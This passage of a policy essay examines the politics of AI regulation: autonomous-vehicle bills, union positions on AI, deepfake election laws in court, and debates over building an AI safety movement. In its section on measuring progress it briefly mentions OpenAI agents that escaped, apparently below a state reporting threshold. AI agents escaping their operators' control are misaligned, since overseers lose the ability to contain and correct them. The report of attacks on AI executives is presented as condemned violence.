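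Manufacturers would have to prepare a safety case, which Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines as a structured argument that a system is safe. According to Smart Cities Dive, Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objected that companies would not have to submit their safety cases routinely.

Rules for driverless trucks advanced more easily as part of a larger bill. In May the House transportation committee voted 62 to 2 for a five-year, $580 billion highway bill that would create the first federal framework for driverless trucks. Members were also voting for roads and bridges, so the result is weak evidence that they wanted driverless trucks. In June, Holland & Knight (2026) still considered it uncertain whether the House would agree on the broader bill or the Senate would take up the subject. *USDOT maps the road ahead for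 autonomous trucks* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports that by October the Transportation Department was laying out its own plan for wider use.

The most explicit labor and safety package is a local bill in Washington, DC, that would limit each robotaxi operator to 200 vehicles and let officials restrict the hours of the cars' remote supervisors. It would also give rideshare drivers the right to organize. Rogers (2026), in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*, wrote that no other city had tried this combination. The council had not voted on the revised bill when he described it in November.

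### Protection or a gap

The failure of AV START in 2018 probably protected the public at first. States kept their powers, and California used them in October 2023 to suspend the permits of the company Cruise. One of Cruise's cars had hit a pedestrian, whom another car had thrown into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. The state acted partly because it said Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its vehicles. AV START might have left California much less able to suspend the permits. The limit of 2,500 exempt vehicles also stayed in place.

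However, a company that put its software in an ordinary car with a steering wheel didn't need an exemption, and no federal rule made it prove that the software could drive. Texas didn't require state authorization for driverless vehicles until it passed a law in 2025, so people there had much less protection than Californians. Federal regulators filled part of the gap in 2021 by ordering companies to report crashes, and they could still force recalls.

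The gap seems to have done limited harm so far. Waymo, the largest American operator of self-driving cars, has published data showing that its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Self-driving cars also arrived years later than their developers had promised, which gave regulators time to learn from small fleets. Frontier AI developers can release a model to millions of people in a day, so a similar stalemate over AI would be more dangerous.

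The stalemate only postponed the problem for drivers. Congress passed neither a job guarantee nor a retraining program for them, and the Teamsters now have to fight over trucks in Congress, the states and the courts.

### A divided labor movement

Construction unions have become some of the AI industry's most useful allies. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reported in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* that data centers accounted for all the growth in private nonresidential construction spending in July 2026, when monthly spending on them reached a record $6.5 billion. An electricians' local in Northern Virginia has taken on hundreds of apprentices. In March the national federation of building trades announced a training partnership with OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that the federation's members were also lobbying Congress and state legislatures against bills hostile to the industry,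 forcing Democrats to choose between the unions and progressives.

Other unions see AI as a threat. At the AFL-CIO convention, the president of National Nurses United said that billionaires wanted to "de-skill" and replace nurses, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). That summer, an official of the Virginia electricians' local defended data centers in The New York Times, and the president of an office workers' union replied in The Guardian that labor should unite against the centers because of the technology they make possible.

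Unions are also divided internally. The AFT trains teachers to use AI in partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Weingarten appeared at the event where Bernie Sanders presented his bill to halt data centers, but she later said her union did not support a national halt. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) describes resistance from ordinary members to leaders who embrace AI.

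As a compromise, the AFL-CIO demands that union members build and run data centers, and that the owners pay a fair share of energy and water costs. A federation that includes both sides can't easily support anything that would stop construction. This is a much bigger obstacle to a halt on large training runs than to a testing rule, which would take very little work away from electricians. Safety advocates who want tests can therefore ask the whole federation for help, while those who want a halt will probably have to approach its unions one at a time.

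### What growing job losses would do

Unions may not become stronger allies as AI replaces more workers, even though their language has hardened. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Shuler called the race to advance AI "reckless and dangerous", and that the Teamsters' president, Sean O'Brien, has called for a safety driver in every robotaxi. But only about 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union, and many of the office workers most exposed to AI do not. When AI replaces union members, the union loses dues and has fewer people who can strike.

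The opposite prediction is that unions will ask for compensation and lose interest in how dangerous the models are. Suppose an employer would save $80,000 a year by automating a job, and the worker would lose $50,000. The employer could pay her $60,000 and both would be better off. As AI becomes cheaper and more capable, the employer saves more and can offer more. Neither has to account for the risk that the same models create for everyone else.

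West Coast dockworkers made such a bargain in 1960. They gave up many rules that had limited the use of machines, and the employers agreed to pay $29 million over about five years to fund early retirement and guaranteed earnings. The union protected its existing members but stopped resisting the technology.

AI politics shows signs of a similar turn. Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would tax large technology companies to pay for training and a stronger safety net. O'Brien and Weingarten both praised it in *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), published by Kelly's office. But unions don't accept every kind of payment. Shuler told Semafor she was skeptical of a plan in which AI companies would give the government shares and the returns would go to the public. Such a plan would also give every recipient an interest in the companies'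 growth.

Compensation will probably take up more of labor's agenda as job losses grow, because members who are out of work need money sooner than they need a safety audit. But it doesn't have to displace safety. Kelly's list of supporters and VitalLaw's report on Weingarten's warning about extinction are both dated September 24. Miners won payments and inspections in the same law in 1969. A tax on AI companies could similarly fund both government model testers and retraining, giving unions and safety advocates a shared reason to defend it.

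## Critics of misinformation as allies

Critics of misinformation, such as election campaigners, journalists' groups and researchers who study propaganda, often want to limit what AI produces, whereas unions mostly want to limit how employers use it. In the United States this can make the critics riskier allies than unions, because courts strike down many limits on speech and many conservatives regard such limits as censorship.

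### Rules about speech and rules about ability

A *content rule* restricts what a system or its users may say. For example, California's AB 2839, passed in 2024, banned distributing a realistic fake video of a candidate if it was reasonably likely to harm her chances. A *capability rule* concerns what a system can do, for example by requiring a test, before release, of whether a model can help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Axios reported that more than 60 of Trump's allies asked him in May 2026 for a capability rule that would require testing and government approval of powerful models.

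An official who enforces a content rule has to decide whether a message is false or harmful, while an evaluator can test a model for dangerous abilities without knowing what any user has said. The distinction isn't perfect, because developers often deal with a dangerous ability by training the model to refuse certain requests. Few people would object to training a chatbot not to give instructions for nerve gas, but the same method could stop it from discussing immigration.

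### Where their aims meet frontier safety

Testing for manipulation is probably the best shared demand. Critics of misinformation worry that models will mislead voters, while safety advocates also worry that a model could talk its operators into giving it more access. In a study published in *Science* in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models. Some training methods made the models up to 51% more persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasion also tended to reduce accuracy. The study produced evidence that both groups could use without anyone having to decide which political opinions a model may express.

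Developers disagree about whether safety tests should cover manipulation. The EU's code of practice requires companies that sign its safety chapter to assess the risk of manipulation, but in April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list of severe risks it tracks.

The groups also share an interest in *provenance marks*, signals in a text or image that show it came from an AI system. A developer can mark text by slightly shifting the model's choice of words in a pattern that software can detect. Anthropic adopted such a mark to comply with the EU's AI Act. Mike Masnick argued on the website Techdirt in August 2026 that the threat behind the EU's rule never really materialized and that the rule mostly burdens people who use the technology properly. For safety advocates, a mark could help investigators trace a fraud to a particular model, though it would do little against a careful attacker,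 who could use a model that adds no mark.

The two groups agree less on incident reporting. Both want companies to report serious misuse, but they would define "serious" differently. A fake video that changed the result of an election would probably not be a reportable incident under California's SB 53, which is about catastrophic risk.

Misinformation researchers and AI safety researchers both risk legal trouble when they study a company without its permission. X sued two nonprofits that had collected posts from its site to study hate speech, although appeals judges seemed to doubt its claims, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. Many AI safety researchers need to attack a model's safeguards, which developers' terms of use often forbid. A law protecting good-faith research could cover both kinds of work.

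### Deepfake laws in court

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, a political satirist, posted a video labeled as parody in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Newsom denounced the video, and on September 17 he signed AB 2839 and a companion law, AB 2655. Kohls's lawyers sued within minutes, by their own account (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, *Kohls v. Bonta*, 2024).

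California's AB 2655 would have made large online platforms remove or label deceptive election content. Judge John Mendez ruled in August 2025 that Section 230, the federal liability shield for websites, overrode it. He didn't consider the First Amendment, and his ruling covered only X and the video site Rumble, Courthouse News reported. California has asked an appeals court to restore the law, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. The ruling may matter less to AI developers than to social media companies, because courts haven't settled whether Section 230 covers text that a company's own model produces.

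AB 2839 applied to the people who made and shared the videos, so Mendez had to decide whether it violated the First Amendment. He agreed with California that political deepfakes can mislead voters and that the state has a compelling interest in protecting elections. But in *Kohls v. Bonta* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), he found that the law singled out speech by its subject and punished fakes that hurt a candidate while allowing fakes that helped one. The state therefore had to show that the law was the least restrictive way to protect elections, and he found that it was not.

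Mendez suggested several narrower laws. California could ban only false statements about when, where or how to vote, or only speech that actually interferes with voting. It could also limit lawsuits to candidates who had suffered harm, whereas AB 2839 let anyone who received a video sue. He also rejected the state's argument that satirists could add a label, because a large disclaimer would "kill the joke".

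Judges in other states have mostly reached similar results.

| Law | What it restricts | Result so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California AB 2839 | Sharing deceptive election media | Judge struck it down, August 2025 |
| California AB 2655 | Platforms that carry such media | Judge ruled against it, August 2025; state appealed |
| Hawaii Act 191 | Reckless sharing of deceptive election ads | Judge struck it down, January 2026 |
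| Montana's law | Undisclosed AI in political ads | Judge blocked it, September 2026 |
| Minnesota's 2023 law | Deepfakes meant to influence elections | In force during a lawsuit |
| Minnesota's 2026 law | Tools that make fake nude images | In force during a lawsuit |

Hawaii's law was struck down even though it let people share such ads with a disclaimer, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). The rulings don't follow party lines, since a Republican president appointed Mendez and Democratic presidents appointed the judges in Hawaii and Montana. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) explained that Minnesota's election law survived for a procedural reason, because the legislator who challenged it had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction.

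A careless alliance with critics of misinformation could give judges a reason to treat a testing rule as a speech law, though these decisions do not threaten such a rule directly. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled against part of a state law that made social media companies report how they define hate speech and disinformation. The court thought this requirement forced the companies to state opinions on controversial subjects. A frontier safety law that made developers publish a policy on "misinformation" could face the same objection, even if its duties on biological weapons were safe from it.

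Laws that require factual disclosure have done better in court so far. A district court refused to block California's law on training-data summaries, which xAI had challenged, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. xAI has appealed. When a law contains both a content rule and a testing rule, a judge can often strike down one and keep the other, but Judge Mendez refused to keep any part of AB 2839.

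### The Take It Down Act

Congress passed a much narrower deepfake law in spring 2025. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including images made with AI. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar sponsored the bill, and Melania Trump campaigned for it. The Senate passed it unanimously, and the House approved it by 409 to 2.

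The law mostly avoids the problem that defeated California's law, because a prosecutor has to show that the person in the image didn't consent, and nobody has to judge whether a political message is true. Several state supreme courts, including Minnesota's, had already upheld laws against sharing real intimate images without consent. Free-speech groups still worried that people would use the removal process against lawful posts, and they later objected to the June 2026 package too.

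Minnesota has gone further by restricting the tools themselves. Its 2026 ban on AI "nudification" passed with 197 legislators in favor and one against, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). The office cited an estimate that xAI's Grok had generated about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. A guest on MPR News (2026) thought Minnesota had a stronger case than California because Minnesota's law doesn't restrict political speech.

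Safety advocates have a stake in xAI's lawsuit against the ban, since the ban regulates what a product can do. If the courts decide that a model's ability to generate something is protected speech, developers could use the same argument against other capability rules. MPR News (2026) reported that the judge refused to suspend the ban, partly because xAI had sued so late, but called the constitutional issues "complex".

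Neither the federal law nor Minnesota's addresses weapons or loss of control. Cruz was trying to override state AI laws within weeks of Trump signing the Take It Down Act. A politician can support a popular rule about fake images and still oppose almost all regulation of frontier models.

### "Safety" as censorship

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. But the center kept working on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons.

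The next month Trump signed an order on "woke AI", which required federal agencies to buy only language models that seek the truth and are ideologically neutral. This was also a content rule, although it applied only to government purchases. On the same day, the White House published an AI plan that recommended both removing references to misinformation from the government's guidelines on AI risk and testing frontier models for threats to national security.

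The administration rejected the misinformation agenda but kept part of the capability agenda. This is the best evidence that the two can be separated politically, and that safety advocates could lose Republican support by combining them. It doesn't prove that an alliance with critics of misinformation caused the hostility to "safety", because the same officials also disliked regulation for economic reasons.

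Conservatives who call AI safety a form of censorship mainly object to who would decide what counts as harmful. Before the 2020 election, Twitter blocked links to a newspaper story about Hunter Biden's laptop. Facebook removed posts claiming that COVID-19 was man-made until May 2021, when more experts were taking the possibility of a laboratory accident seriously. In 2024 Google's Gemini generated pictures of racially diverse Nazi soldiers, which convinced many conservatives that developers were building their politics into their models. Conservatives conclude from this history that officials and experts with power over "harmful" speech will eventually use it against them.

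The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* applies this argument to AI. It calls "safety" the most elastic word in Washington because it can mean either protecting children or suppressing inconvenient answers. It also complains that the standards would be written and enforced by institutions with no meaningful conservative representation. Liberty Justice Center (2026) made a similar point about AB 2655, urging the courts not to make the government the "arbiter of truth" in political debate. Another brief against that law, Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), argues that the law would encourage platforms to remove too much content.

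The objection is strong against a law like AB 2839, and Mendez accepted much of it. It is much weaker against a test of whether a model can design a pathogen, since the result doesn't depend on the evaluator's politics. A test for manipulation falls in between, because someone has to choose the political topics and decide what counts as manipulation.

Safety advocates may be accused of censorship even if they avoid critics of misinformation. The Dossier's main target was Humans First, a conservative campaign group. It called the group a "censorship vehicle", partly because the founders worked at the Center for AI Safety, which is best known for warning about extinction. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for public dislike of AI in November 2025. He aimed the phrase at people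 who fear catastrophe, whatever they think about misinformation.

The same grievance can also make conservatives want regulation. According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), Amy Kremer, the Trump ally who leads Humans First, argued that the billionaires who "deplatformed President Trump" now want to develop dangerous AI without limits. Her group organized the May 2026 letter asking for mandatory testing. Progressives can likewise worry about how conservatives would use regulation. Spitfire News warned that Republican officials would enforce any AI law passed while Trump was president, and that the law's left-wing supporters would have little say in how they did it.

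### Fraud and impersonation

Supporters of deepfake laws reply that fraud and impersonation hurt both parties. Before New Hampshire's 2024 primary, robocalls imitating President Biden's voice told Democrats not to vote. In 2025 someone used AI to impersonate Secretary of State Marco Rubio in messages to foreign ministers. WashU Law's *Political Media* lists Alabama and Arizona, which have Republican-controlled legislatures, among the states with election deepfake laws. In Montana, two legislators running in Republican primaries complained about altered mailers that showed them waving a pride flag, according to Drew's *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law*.

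The Montana case also shows the limits of this reply. Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* that the judge ruled for the political committee accused of breaking the law. A fraud law would be legally safer, because fraud requires a victim who relied on the lie and was harmed by it. Mendez pointed out that AB 2839 required neither. But a law limited to fraud would leave out most of the political falsehoods that critics of misinformation care about, so the version that both parties and the courts can accept may not satisfy the critics who asked for it.

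### What voters think

Most Americans worry about people getting inaccurate information from AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Judge strikes down California law restricting AI deepfake content during elections* (2025). People who share this worry may still disagree about laws to address it. In a 2023 Pew survey, 70% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans wanted the government to restrict false information online, even if this limited freedom of information.

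An experiment by Ruth Appel, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, published the same year, suggests that Republicans and Democrats disagree about more than the facts. Even when Republicans agreed that a headline was false, they were half as likely as Democrats to want it removed and more than twice as likely to call its removal censorship. Better fact-checking alone would therefore not win them over.

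Neither result is about frontier AI, and there is little evidence on how a misinformation argument changes each party's support for AI rules. A good experiment would show people the same testing bill with and without a section on false content, then compare how the section changes support among Democrats and Republicans. It could also replace the section with one on fraud, to test whether Republicans object to any rule about fakes or only to officials judging political speech.

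Without experimental evidence on alliances with critics of misinformation, Senate vote counts are a reason for caution. These critics have most of their influence with Democrats, many of whom already favor AI regulation, so they may bring a bill on AI testing few new votes. The bill would still need some Republicans to reach 60 votes, and a section on false content could lose their support.

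## Who controls a broad movement, and what it does to experts' credibility

Copyright holders, unions and critics of misinformation have their own organizations and leaders. Some safety advocates want to build a popular movement of their own by recruiting people with all kinds of complaints about AI and interesting them in catastrophic risk. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued in his September 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that such a movement would probably do more harm than good.

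Leicht still thinks that safety advocates need public support, but he would rather they get it from separate organizations that each speak for one group or cause, such as workers or artists. His model is Encode, a youth group that made progress by working on laws against sexual abuse images of children. Such groups can still form a broad coalition, as they did against federal preemption. Leicht opposes a mass movement that safety advocates create and fund themselves.

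His predictions are hard to test because the movement is still small. In early 2026 its largest protests drew only 200 to 300 people. But several organizations have tried to build a broad movement since he wrote, and their experience provides some evidence.

### Fixed demands and changing policies

People usually join a movement because of a particular demand, and they may feel betrayed if its leaders drop it. Leicht thinks fixed demands suit AI safety badly because the most useful policies change with the technology. If campaigners had built a movement around halting AI at the level of GPT-4, or at 10²⁵ training operations, their demand would have been unworkable by 2025. Some modest demands, such as whistleblower protection, stay useful for longer, but they don't excite people.

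PauseAI leaders Da Rui and Fournes accept part of this in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They agree that a movement needs one clear demand, which for PauseAI is a pause under a binding international treaty. They describe the pause as a way to prevent catastrophe and say they would support a better way of doing so. In their view, a movement's job is to show politicians that voters care about the danger, while policy organizations write the proposals.

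Something like this division of labor worked for the British factory campaigners. They pressed for a ten-hour day for seventeen years while officials and inspectors wrote the more precise rules. But those officials didn't need the campaigners' permission, whereas a safety group that wanted to drop its demand for a pause in exchange for mandatory testing might lose its supporters if they didn't agree.

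Leicht's example is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different reasons behind one demand. He argues that their support could not be transferred to another issue. This looks less convincing now that Nigel Farage has rebuilt much of that following around immigration. A movement can evidently adopt new demands if its members already care about them, but that is little help to advocates who need supporters to switch from one computing threshold to another.

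Professional groups can be inflexible too. In June 2026 the leading safety organizations rejected the Obernolte-Trahan draft, which offered them outside audits, because it would have overridden state laws. They may have been right, but no mass membership forced them to refuse.

Leicht also argues that a safety movement could not tell whether it was succeeding, because nobody can measure a fall in the risk of extinction. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, so they can move from seat belts to speed limits without losing their sense of purpose. Some of a safety movement's apparent victories might even be harmful, for example if companies stopped releasing their most advanced models but kept using them internally.

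A shared goal gives climate campaigners an advantage over AI campaigners. Cathy Rogers, a researcher at Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer (*Will AI safety become a mass movement?*) that climate groups disagree about a lot but all want to slow and reverse warming. She wondered whether AI groups could ever agree on a single goal, and suggested they might if they met regularly.

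The number of serious AI incidents could be a rough measure of progress. However, OpenAI's escaped agents apparently fell below California's reporting threshold, and a catastrophe might happen without a series of smaller accidents first. Leicht's critics don't have a good answer to this problem yet.

### Whether popular causes take over

Leicht expects more popular issues to take over any movement that safety advocates build. A few arguments about rogue AI won't attract many people, so organizers will have to appeal to fears about jobs, the environment or inequality. These fears may then determine what the movement asks for. He warns that politicians could satisfy a general wish for AI regulation with laws that do little about catastrophic risk.

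The public's priorities support his view. In a 2025 Seismic Foundation survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, respondents ranked existential risk lowest. Every demographic group did so, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The survey also found that women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, although few women work in AI safety, particularly in technical jobs.

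Alex McCoy, a progressive organizer, thinks the low ranking is a reason to find allies. He told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI in some form, and that the organized groups that take part will shape the law. Safety advocates can't match the industry's money alone, so if they stay out of mass politics, Congress will leave out their concerns. He added that people who worry most about their jobs may also believe AI could become uncontrollable.

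John Sherman, a former television producer who now runs the AI Risk Network, also wants safety advocates to approach people who are worried about their children or a nearby data center. He cares most about extinction but thinks advocates have to "take side roads" to reach the public, because talking about extinction directly hasn't worked.

Holly Elmore's "broad church" is more restrictive. People can join PauseAI US for any reason, but they must support a pause. Felix de Simone, one of its organizers, described the same condition to Transformer. PauseAI, the global organization, has separate leadership and tries to prevent drift through its structure. Local chapters can make many of their own decisions but may not contradict its founding documents, and da Rui and Fournes say the central organization can withdraw a chapter's right to use the name.

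These rules control what the organization says, but its members can still have other priorities. A founding director of PauseAI Australia has estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. The group still tries to bring its conversations with politicians back to extinction. Members who joined over copyright might well march for a pause but not write letters about biological weapons tests when the group needs them.

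Humans First tried to organize the left and the right together. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, it grew out of 2025 discussions between Joe Allen, a writer close to Steve Bannon, and the two leaders of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). The group launched in March 2026 as a nonpartisan organization. McCoy ran its left wing, and Amy Kremer, a former Tea Party activist who helped organize the Trump rally of January 6, 2021, ran its right wing.

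The arrangement lasted about a month. In April Humans First became a conservative organization with Kremer as its chair. She told the Washington Examiner that the left and the right operate completely differently and even use different words. Allen left because of the split. McCoy helped turn the left wing into a separate organization and then left too.

By summer Humans First was putting much of its effort into data centers, with a national day of protest in July and a bus tour planned for September. Leicht had predicted this kind of drift, but it was incomplete. In May the group had organized the letter from Trump's allies asking for mandatory testing, and in July Kremer was still making the case for AI safety to members of Congress.

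Many critics of biased or exploitative AI fear that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its immediate harms, or emphasized its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophic risk but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more throughout.

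These results should reassure unions and civil rights groups that are considering an alliance with safety advocates. They are less reassuring for the safety advocates, who fear that their allies' concerns will displace their own. People can worry about both, but Congress has limited time and may act only on the more popular concern.

Safety advocates now share a stage with people who have many other concerns about AI. One example is the event that Sanders and Bannon were due to address in September 2026, which the Future of Life Institute, the organizer of the Pro-Human declaration, called the Pro-Human Assembly. Curi (2026), in *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*, lists speakers including Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic over safety fears, two actors, the archbishop of San Francisco, and Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after talking to a chatbot. Garcia wanted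 Congress to protect children, and told Curi that parents would not accept a bad AI law in return for a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act. Randi Weingarten of the teachers' union cited an agreement with Microsoft on students' data as an example of the solutions she had in mind.

Some groups with other priorities have moved toward the safety advocates' view. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group known for campaigning against AI in surveillance and warfare, published *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* in 2026. Its director, Evan Greer, didn't trust the AI companies but wanted people to believe their warnings. She asked for rules that would prevent future harm as well as hold companies responsible for past harm.

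Popular causes haven't displaced frontier safety in Congress so far. The FRONTIER Act and the Senate's September draft were mainly about catastrophic risk, and so were most of Senator Hickenlooper's requests after the midterms. Leicht's prediction has partly come true for Humans First, but not yet for federal bills. Congress has passed none of these bills, so popular causes could still displace frontier safety.

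Katja Grace, an AI researcher, thinks this danger is exaggerated. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she argues that involving the public is not very dangerous, and that badly designed rules will often just slow AI down, which does far less harm than regulating it too little. This is a good answer for people who share her view of the stakes, if the rules slow frontier development, but local halts on data centers may hardly delay it.

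### When real support looks staged

In 2025 nearly all senators voted to remove the ban on state AI laws. Leicht thinks they did so because they believed public opposition to it was genuine. If safety groups had visibly built a campaign on the populist right beforehand, supporters of the ban could have dismissed the opposition as *astroturf*, a paid imitation of a grassroots movement.

Organizers reply that a vote counts no matter who persuaded the voter. Leicht answers that politicians care about 5,000 protesters mainly as a sign that many more people feel the same way, and that the protesters stop being a useful sign if someone recruited and placed them there.

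Humans First soon provided a test. Two people from CAIS incorporated it in January 2026, and CAIS gave it a loan to get started. CAIS itself had received more than $10.5 million by early 2024 from a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. The foundation is associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and its main backer is the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. (Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.)

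The Dossier used this history to call the whole group astroturf. It reported that before the April rebranding, almost everyone on the group's Instagram account worked for organizations aligned with effective altruism. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that Humans First had taken no money from Moskovitz and was already independent when she joined. By summer the group had not repaid the loan, and Kremer would not tell Transformer how large the loan was.

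The accusation spread to people who had nothing to do with the funding. Logan Dobson of the consulting firm Targeted Victory claimed, apparently wrongly, that protesters in one of the group's photographs were AI-generated. A Transformer reporter who visited a July protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, found more than 30 people standing in rain and wildfire smoke to oppose a data center. Few of those she spoke to knew much about Humans First beyond its name. As Leicht had predicted, critics were using funded organizing to discredit real opposition.

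AI's defenders have also grouped together critics who have little in common. Sandy Bahr, who directs a Sierra Club chapter in Arizona, told the New York Times, in the article carried by the Miami Herald, that "doomers" was a new name for her. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, accepts that some people sincerely fear extinction but objects to organizations that survey the public to find messages that will turn people against AI.

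But Leicht also feared that officials would start dismissing all public support for regulation, and this has not happened. More than 800 community groups in 49 states were campaigning against data centers by spring 2026, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. No foundation could plausibly have staged so much opposition, and President Trump responded to it by promising that technology companies would pay for their own power. Transformer found that the complaints about Humans First came mostly from posts on X and private conversations in Washington. The complaints still seem to have contributed to the group's decision to become purely conservative.

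An organizer's reputation can also hurt the people she is trying to help. Before the Kenilworth protest, some progressives wrote to Renee Spaziani, a local organizer, with worries about the conservative politics of Humans First. Spaziani wanted to talk about the data center, but reporters kept asking her about Kremer and January 6. Leicht recommends separate organizations with narrow causes, which would have made this less likely.

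### Whether experts get the blame

Safety researchers rely on officials' trust, and Leicht fears that a movement's most extreme members will damage that trust. He accepts that radical groups can help moderate ones if the public sees the two as clearly distinct, but he doubts that AI safety groups can stay distinct when the same donors fund both the protesters and the policy experts.

Experimental evidence on radical flank effects is fairly encouraging. In 2022 the sociologist Brent Simpson and his colleagues Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about climate change. People read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement. The moderate group was always described the same way, but people supported it more when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, apparently because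 the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. A radical agenda did not have this effect.

A later study by Markus Ostarek, Simpson, Rogers and others examined a real protest. They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The increase was small, and the study had no comparison group unexposed to the protest.

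The radicals themselves usually lose public support. In earlier experiments, Feinberg, Willer and another colleague found that extreme tactics such as blocking highways and vandalizing property reduced support for the movements that used them. Rogers told Transformer about Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the group, and it declared that it had failed, but the protests drew attention to insulation, and more moderate groups then won policy changes.

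Participants in the 2022 experiments knew which group had done what, but people following AI politics often don't. PauseAI and PauseAI US have different leaders and approaches but nearly the same name, and da Rui and Fournes had to begin their appeal for funds by explaining that it was about only one of them. The experiments also measured the public's opinions, while an expert's access depends on a few officials who may judge her by who funds her.

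Leicht's worry about careless rhetoric already has a real example in Sherman, an organizer who is now one of the most prominent supporters of a broader movement. CAIS hired him as its director of public engagement, then parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the companies' laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut the companies down.

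A much more serious test came on April 10, 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters and reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about existential risk from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. Within two days, police also arrested two people with no reported connection to the man over shots fired at the house.

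PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment." Most prominent safety advocates condemned it too, including some of Altman's harshest critics, according to jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots*. But on Instagram, some users praised the attacker or asked how to pay his bail. In Indiana that month, someone fired 13 shots at the home of a councilman who had approved a data center and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS".

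Transformer suggested that safety advocates had spread alarm without first building a movement that could give angry people something useful to do. That may be true, but one attack isn't enough evidence to show it. The suspect allegedly turned to violence even though he had found PauseAI, which offers its members peaceful work. An open organization can ban violence and expel people who advocate it, but it can't vet everyone who reads its messages.

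The experts did not visibly lose access after the attack. Five weeks later, Humans First published its letter from Trump's allies, and by September senators from both parties were negotiating over catastrophic risk. The OpenAI incident that summer probably explains much of this, so later events may have hidden damage from the attack. Hostility to the experts, such as David Sacks's, began before the attack. On the evidence so far, Leicht's prediction about the experts' credibility has not come true, but a second attack, or one that killed someone, could change that quickly.

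### What expert access has won

Supporters of a broad movement argue that quiet work by experts has achieved little that lasted. In late 2025 Transformer listed the main successes of that work as President Biden's 2023 order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and the testing requirements in the EU's AI Act. By then Trump had rescinded Biden's order, and the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its Act.

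The argument leaves out state legislation. Specialists shaped the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, all of which were still in force or due to take effect in late 2026. A press release from the California State Senate describes the Illinois law as the first in the country to require outside safety auditors. But these laws also needed support from outside the safety community, as SB 53's long list of supporters shows. They support combining expert drafting with a coalition more than they support either side of this dispute.

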